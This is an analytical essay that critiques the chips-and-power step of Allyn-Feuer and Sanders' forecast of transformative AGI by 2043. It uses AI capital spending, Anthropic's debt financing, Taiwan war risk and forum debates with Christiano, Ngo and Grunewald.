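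The $100 billion part of this is out of date. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each expect to spend more than that in 2026. Their combined capital spending was $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz, and their guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion. According to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this goes on AI (Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment), but the four companies will have spent over a trillion dollars in 2025 and 2026. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend another trillion in 2027.

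The trillion-dollar figure also covered only power plants. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost up to $50 billion, so 100 GW could cost up to $5 trillion. That total is higher than the paper's, but it makes electricity less likely to be the part that nobody will pay for. At $1 to $10 per watt, generation costs only 2% to 20% of Huang's figure. A company about to spend $50 billion on a datacenter can afford to pay well over the usual price for power if that gets the datacenter running a year sooner.

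The authors' argument about financing was stronger, because spending has begun to exceed the money coming in. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies can't keep raising their spending by 80% a year from their own profits unless they start earning much more from AI.

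### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic fits the speculative company the authors had in mind more closely than Amazon does. It announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the buildout.

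About $34.5 billion of that is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that protected debt. They wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's protection and ranks behind the rest for repayment. Another $15.2 billion is for five datacenter projects, where Google has promised to cover some of the missed rent if Anthropic's landlord, Fluidstack, can't pay.

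Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, and the case is good evidence against the authors' claim that such sums would be "wildly difficult" to raise. But the details partly support the authors. Lenders are releasing the chip money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, the kind of gradual financing they predicted. Only $4.5 billion of the chip debt went ahead without a guarantee. Broadcom and Google both depend on the AI boom, so their guarantees would be worth less if the boom ended, which is when lenders would need them.

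Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, but this is still mostly a plan. The Information described capital, rather than computing hardware, as the main bottleneck in an article promoting a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies don't have Google's profits or credit, so finance may limit them well before it limits the largest firms.

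Investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political limits on datacenter construction. An index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

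This supports the authors' view that uncertain returns can hold back investment, though it's too early to see an effect on construction. At the end of October, just before the worst of the fall, the big technology companies were still telling investors they would spend more in 2027. Microsoft had cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but it did so because suppliers were delivering capacity late. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that datacenter growth will depend on market sentiment and financing conditions, and a longer slump would test that.

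### When does the building start?

Sanders and his coauthor thought the odds of getting 10 to 100 GW of power to a few places might be "quite high" if the world started building at once. But they thought investors might need another dozen years of progress before they could see that AGI would be profitable and how much power it would need. Serious building would then start around 2035, about eight years before the deadline.

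Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a similar argument in more detail. Epoch expects investors to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each step before taking the next. Bigger steps also take longer to complete. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

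Construction has started about ten years earlier than the authors feared. Investors didn't have to wait for AGI, because weaker AI was already selling. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level at the end of 2025. Gradual investment has also been fast. The four companies' spending grew by 84% in 2025 and should grow by at least 74% in 2026. At 80% a year, spending rises tenfold in about four years.

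The argument is still a good one for the largest cases. Companies are building for the AI they can sell now, and they could reach 100 GW without anyone having to bet on AGI. If investors wait until 2035 to pay for the other 900 GW, the world will have to add more than 110 GW a year for AI alone, almost as much as it now adds for all uses.

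## Is the step a separate hurdle, and could AI itself lower it?

When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, they asked critics to supply better probabilities, but many objected to the list of steps instead. Some said the paper was an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If you split an event into enough stages and put a probability on each, the product is tiny, especially if you forget that there may be other ways past a stage. Another commenter replied that the fallacy was based on only two examples, and that people often use the same method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something.

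Sanders asked which alternative routes the paper had missed. Better algorithms are an obvious candidate for chips and power, since they could make the extra fabs unnecessary.

### Does AGI need more chips at all?

Zach Stein-Perlman thought the world probably already had enough chips for AGI by 2043 "without further scaling up production". He also argued that algorithms and computing largely substitute for each other, so it isn't useful to ask whether there is enough of one without specifying the other. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, couldn't tell what scaling up "massively" meant, because the number of chips needed depends on how good the algorithms are. He suggested estimating several quantities and checking whether their product was large enough.

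Sanders told Stein-Perlman that the step deserved a probability because nobody could be 100% sure of having enough chips. That's true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 46% and 95%. He gave Christiano a better reply, agreeing completely with his suggestion and saying the paper already followed it by averaging over a wide range of needs. If Christiano wanted more weight on the lower needs, that was "a totally fair disagreement".

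The disagreement matters quite a lot for this step. If AGI needs a tenth as much hardware in every row of the paper's seven-row table, each row takes the odds of the one above it, and the 46% rises to about 60%. If AGI needs a hundredth as much, the figure rises to about 74%.

Stein-Perlman's claim can also be checked against the paper's figures. The four largest AI chip designers used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025. If production stayed at that level and chips lasted five years, the world would have about 2 million wafers in use. The table below leaves out training and assumes that by 2038 those wafers carry X100s, the paper's imagined chip, and that 250 million machines do a tenth of the world's work.

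| Computing per worker | X100s | Wafers | Power | Share of need that 2 million wafers would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 FLOPS | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 5 GW | 40 times over |
| 1e16 FLOPS | 25 million | 500,000 | 50 GW | 4 times over |
| 1e17 FLOPS | 250 million | 5 million | 500 GW | 40% |
| 1e18 FLOPS | 2.5 billion | 50 million | 5,000 GW | 4% |

So Stein-Perlman is right if a worker needs up to about 4e16 FLOPS, and wrong across most of the authors' range of 1e16 to 1e18. The margin is thinner if future hardware uses as much silicon per gigawatt as Nvidia's Rubin, because even 1e16 FLOPS per worker would then require slightly more than 2 million wafers.

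### How much computing does a worker need?

The paper's range comes from dividing its estimate of the brain's computing power, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPS, by a thousand. Other estimates are much lower. One forecaster who debated Sanders on the forum cited the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, whose central estimate was 1e15 FLOPS. A machine that matched Carlsmith's estimate would belong in the first row of the table even if its algorithms were no more efficient than the brain's.

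Christiano tested the paper's estimate on self-driving cars. Driving uses a lot of what brains are good at, such as perception, prediction and control. If a brain matches 1e17 FLOPS of computing and driving takes a tenth of it, a car should need about 1e16 FLOPS. He thought existing self-driving cars used about 1e14, so on the paper's estimate, it should be shocking that they work at all.

Sanders called this an "excellent argument" and said that maybe he should update his view, though he found himself resisting. He pointed out that the cars still couldn't handle much of what human drivers can, such as unmapped roads or a firefighter waving them past a burning car. Perhaps those abilities require several orders of magnitude more computing. He conceded that the paper should have modelled how AGI's needs would fall over time. The authors expected the first AGIs to be very inefficient and later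 ones to improve quickly, but the table treats the need as fixed.

Existing language models are also evidence for the lower rows. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. A model that used a trillion parameters per token and wrote 130 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words in ten seconds, would need about 2.6e14 FLOPS, a fortieth of the paper's lowest figure. Even if one worker's job took ten copies running at once, the total would be only 2.6e15 FLOPS.

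The trillion is an illustration, since the leading labs don't generally publish the sizes of their models. The calculation also leaves out the extra computation needed for long documents, and the fact that chips often use only a small part of their computing power when a model generates text. The biggest uncertainty is whether a machine that could do nearly every job would resemble current models at all. Still, given these numbers, it's hard to consider a need for 1 billion wafers as likely as a need for 100,000.

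### Can you multiply steps that go together?

One commenter argued that you can only multiply probabilities if the events are independent, and that cheap AGI and mass production of chips are strongly correlated. Sanders agreed that they were "massively correlated", but said his 46% forecast for chip production already allowed for this because it assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. Without that assumption, the forecast would have been much lower.

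Sanders is right about the mathematics. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, however closely they are related. The method goes wrong only if the estimate for the second event doesn't really assume that the first has happened.

The estimate of the need for chips isn't fully conditional on passing the price step, because the table still gives weight to AGI that would cost too much to pass it.

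Sanders made a related mistake in his exchange with Christiano. He said he could be persuaded to lower his estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the price step. He didn't think this would affect later steps much, because they already assumed the price step had succeeded, but it should. The paper's main range for AGI's computing needs runs from 1e16 to 1e25 FLOPS, and roughly the part below 1e18 passes the price step. If the whole range moves down a hundredfold, the part that passes runs from 1e14 to 1e18, and its midpoint falls from 1e17 to 1e16. AGI that passes the price step would then typically need a tenth as many chips, which would raise the probability of the chips-and-power step by about 14 percentage points.

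Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did more to make their estimate for chip supply conditional, assuming that a world on track for AGI would build fabs and power plants "at a far faster pace than today". Erich Grunewald doubted that they had gone far enough. He noted that the X100 wasn't far from what you would get by extending the existing trend in chip prices for two decades, so the imagined world looked much like the ordinary one. He also thought it was hard to imagine a conditional world without anchoring on the present, and that this error would lower the overall probability further with every extra step. It's hard to check whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this error, because they never give their unconditional estimate.

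The two steps also risk counting the same shortage twice. If chips were scarce, cloud companies would charge more for them, and AGI might cost over $25 an hour for that reason alone. So if the price step refers to what customers would actually pay, meeting it would already imply that supply had kept up with much of the demand. The authors seem to have had production costs in mind, which keeps the two steps separate, but their price step then leaves out the high prices that a shortage would cause.

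### Would more fabs mean less risk from Taiwan?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, so they put the chance of avoiding such a delay at 70%. Most of the risk came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which had 92% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing in 2019. But the war step comes later and assumes that the chips-and-power step has succeeded. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that if the world had massively expanded chip production, Taiwan would probably matter much less.

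Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said the authors were perhaps too anchored to where chips were made at the time. In a footnote, the paper also concedes that it might make more sense to judge chip production assuming no war or other disaster interferes, though it says the order of the steps matters more for 2100 than for 2043.

The criticism is strongest for the largest cases, where companies would have to build many new fabs and could put a lot of them outside Taiwan. In the smaller cases, AI companies could mostly take over existing production lines, which would do little to reduce the risk because many of those lines are in Taiwan.

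Ben West asked why losing TSMC would be so serious when Samsung was only about one generation behind. Sanders replied that the loss would delay AGI by a few years but not make it impossible. Nvidia would have to win capacity from Samsung's other customers, adapt its designs to Samsung's process and wait for new fabs. By 2035 Nvidia might already be using much of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's, in which case it would have no other supplier to turn to. Sanders thought that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably do so in the last five or ten years before then, so a delay of a few years might have a 50% chance of pushing it past the deadline. West accepted this.

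None of this changes the overall forecast much. If extra fabs halved the risk of a war that derails AGI development, the chance of avoiding such a war would rise from 70% to 85%, and the probability of AGI by 2043 would rise from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

### Could AI speed up the building?

Several critics thought the authors had underestimated how much AI would help. Grunewald expected that in any world heading for AGI by 2043, very capable systems would already be speeding up research in 2030 and 2035. Christiano thought automated research would be among the most important considerations in the forecast.

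Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give several reasons to doubt that AI itself could make this step much easier. Fabs and power plants take years to build and depend on scarce natural resources that are also slow to develop. The first AGIs will probably be about as clever as people, or somewhat cleverer, and won't instantly solve logistical problems that thousands of smart people have worked on for decades. They will also probably arrive late, with little time left to use them before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they have allowed for some help from AI anyway. For example, in their table they give a 5% chance that wafer production grows by 85% a year for 15 years.

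The point about timing is weaker than it looks. AGI may well arrive late or not at all, but the 46% applies only if the earlier steps succeed by 2043, which requires AGI to come early enough to become cheap and get good robot bodies by then. Sanders told Ngo that he expected AGI to come "quite some time" before transformative AGI.

In the forum discussion, Sanders also considered how AI might speed up research. OpenAI had about 400 employees, who could do the work of 800 if AI automated half their work. He thought this would be useful but didn't think it would be "path-breaking". He argued that even AGI that cost the same as a human researcher might not change much at first, because the world already has millions of smart people who could work on AI but don't, and the limit was willingness to spend.

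Grunewald replied that AGI that cost the same as a human would be worth far more. It could work around the clock, which might make it three or four times as productive, and a company could copy it at will. Sanders agreed that it would have immense economic value, but thought equipment would still hold research back. He imagined research that depended equally on labour and capital. In a standard economic model with those shares, quadrupling labour without adding equipment only doubles output.

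This argument is reasonable for research and probably stronger for construction. A fab needs machines that other firms have to make first, and extra designers don't help much if the mirrors for those machines take years to produce. But willingness to spend was a poor example of a fixed limit. AI far short of AGI has already led companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and better AI would probably lead them to spend more.

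Sanders also argued that an AGI can't help build the hardware needed to create it. He wrote that if training an early AGI took 3e30 to 3e35 operations, assuming its help in building that much computing would be "putting the cart before the horse".

The logic is right, but the numbers are much too high. In the paper, 3e30 to 3e35 is the total for about a thousand training runs a year, and a single run takes 1e27 to 1e32. So training the first AGI would take between about 300 and 32 million X100s running for a year. By the paper's figures, an AGI workforce doing a tenth of the world's labour would need 20 million to 2 billion. Unless training took a great deal of compute and running the AGI took very little, most of the chips would still have to be made after the first AGI existed, and it could help make them.

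How much AI could help depends on how long the remaining projects take, and there is little sign that it has shortened them so far. The five-year wait for gas turbines reflects the rush of orders more than AI's abilities, but a wait that long would leave an AGI that arrived in the late 2030s little time to help before 2043.

AI could probably lower the hurdle sooner by reducing the number of chips AGI needs. New algorithms don't require new fabs, and existing fabs can produce better-designed chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect most of the hardware improvement to come from chip design. They are much more pessimistic about transistors, which are running into physical limits on energy efficiency. Even with superhuman AGI, Sanders didn't expect the world to move away from semiconductor transistors in less than 15 years.

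### What if something speeds everything up?

Ngo also complained that the paper lists five things that could derail AGI but nothing that could put it back on track. Grunewald had noticed the same imbalance. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by 2030.

Ngo suggested three accelerating events: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent AGI that provides key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that sends investment soaring. He gave each a 5% chance of getting a world that was otherwise off track to AGI in time. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On the authors' figures, the world has only a 1% chance of being on track and a 38% chance of avoiding derailment if it is. Ngo's total is therefore:

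0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% ≈ 14%

This is more than 30 times the authors' 0.4%. Sanders replied that they hadn't explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that assigning them one was "very reasonable" and leads to much higher numbers.

The calculation shows that a forecast as low as 0.4% is very sensitive to anything it leaves out. It is much weaker evidence for 14%, because nearly all of that figure comes from the three 5% guesses. Ngo also leaves out the risk of war, regulation and other disasters in the accelerated scenarios. If those scenarios have the same 38% chance of avoiding such disasters as the rest, the total falls to about 6%.

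Each event also has to make up for every step that would otherwise have failed. An investment boom could pay for fabs and power plants, but it might not produce the missing algorithms or good robots. Ngo recognised that worlds that are off track might be hard to rescue because they could miss the deadline by decades. But he pointed out that even a 1% chance for each event would raise the forecast to around 3%. He disagreed with the paper mainly because he saw better algorithms, cheaper computing, better robots and more chips as parts of one trend, so he expected the first five steps to succeed or fail together much more often than the paper implies.

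Sanders has also reportedly bet $4,000 on AGI-driven economic growth. He had been arguing on the forum with a forecaster who counted AI as transformative if world output or energy use rose 30% above its previous peak in a single year, or if fewer than a billion people were left alive. Sanders called the forecaster's probabilities "wildly high", partly because the first AGI might be so expensive and uneven that it would take years or decades to have that effect. He said he was looking forward to setting up a bet. The outcome of a bet on growth would be weak evidence about chips and power in particular, since growth could disappoint for many other reasons, including slow progress on algorithms or robots.
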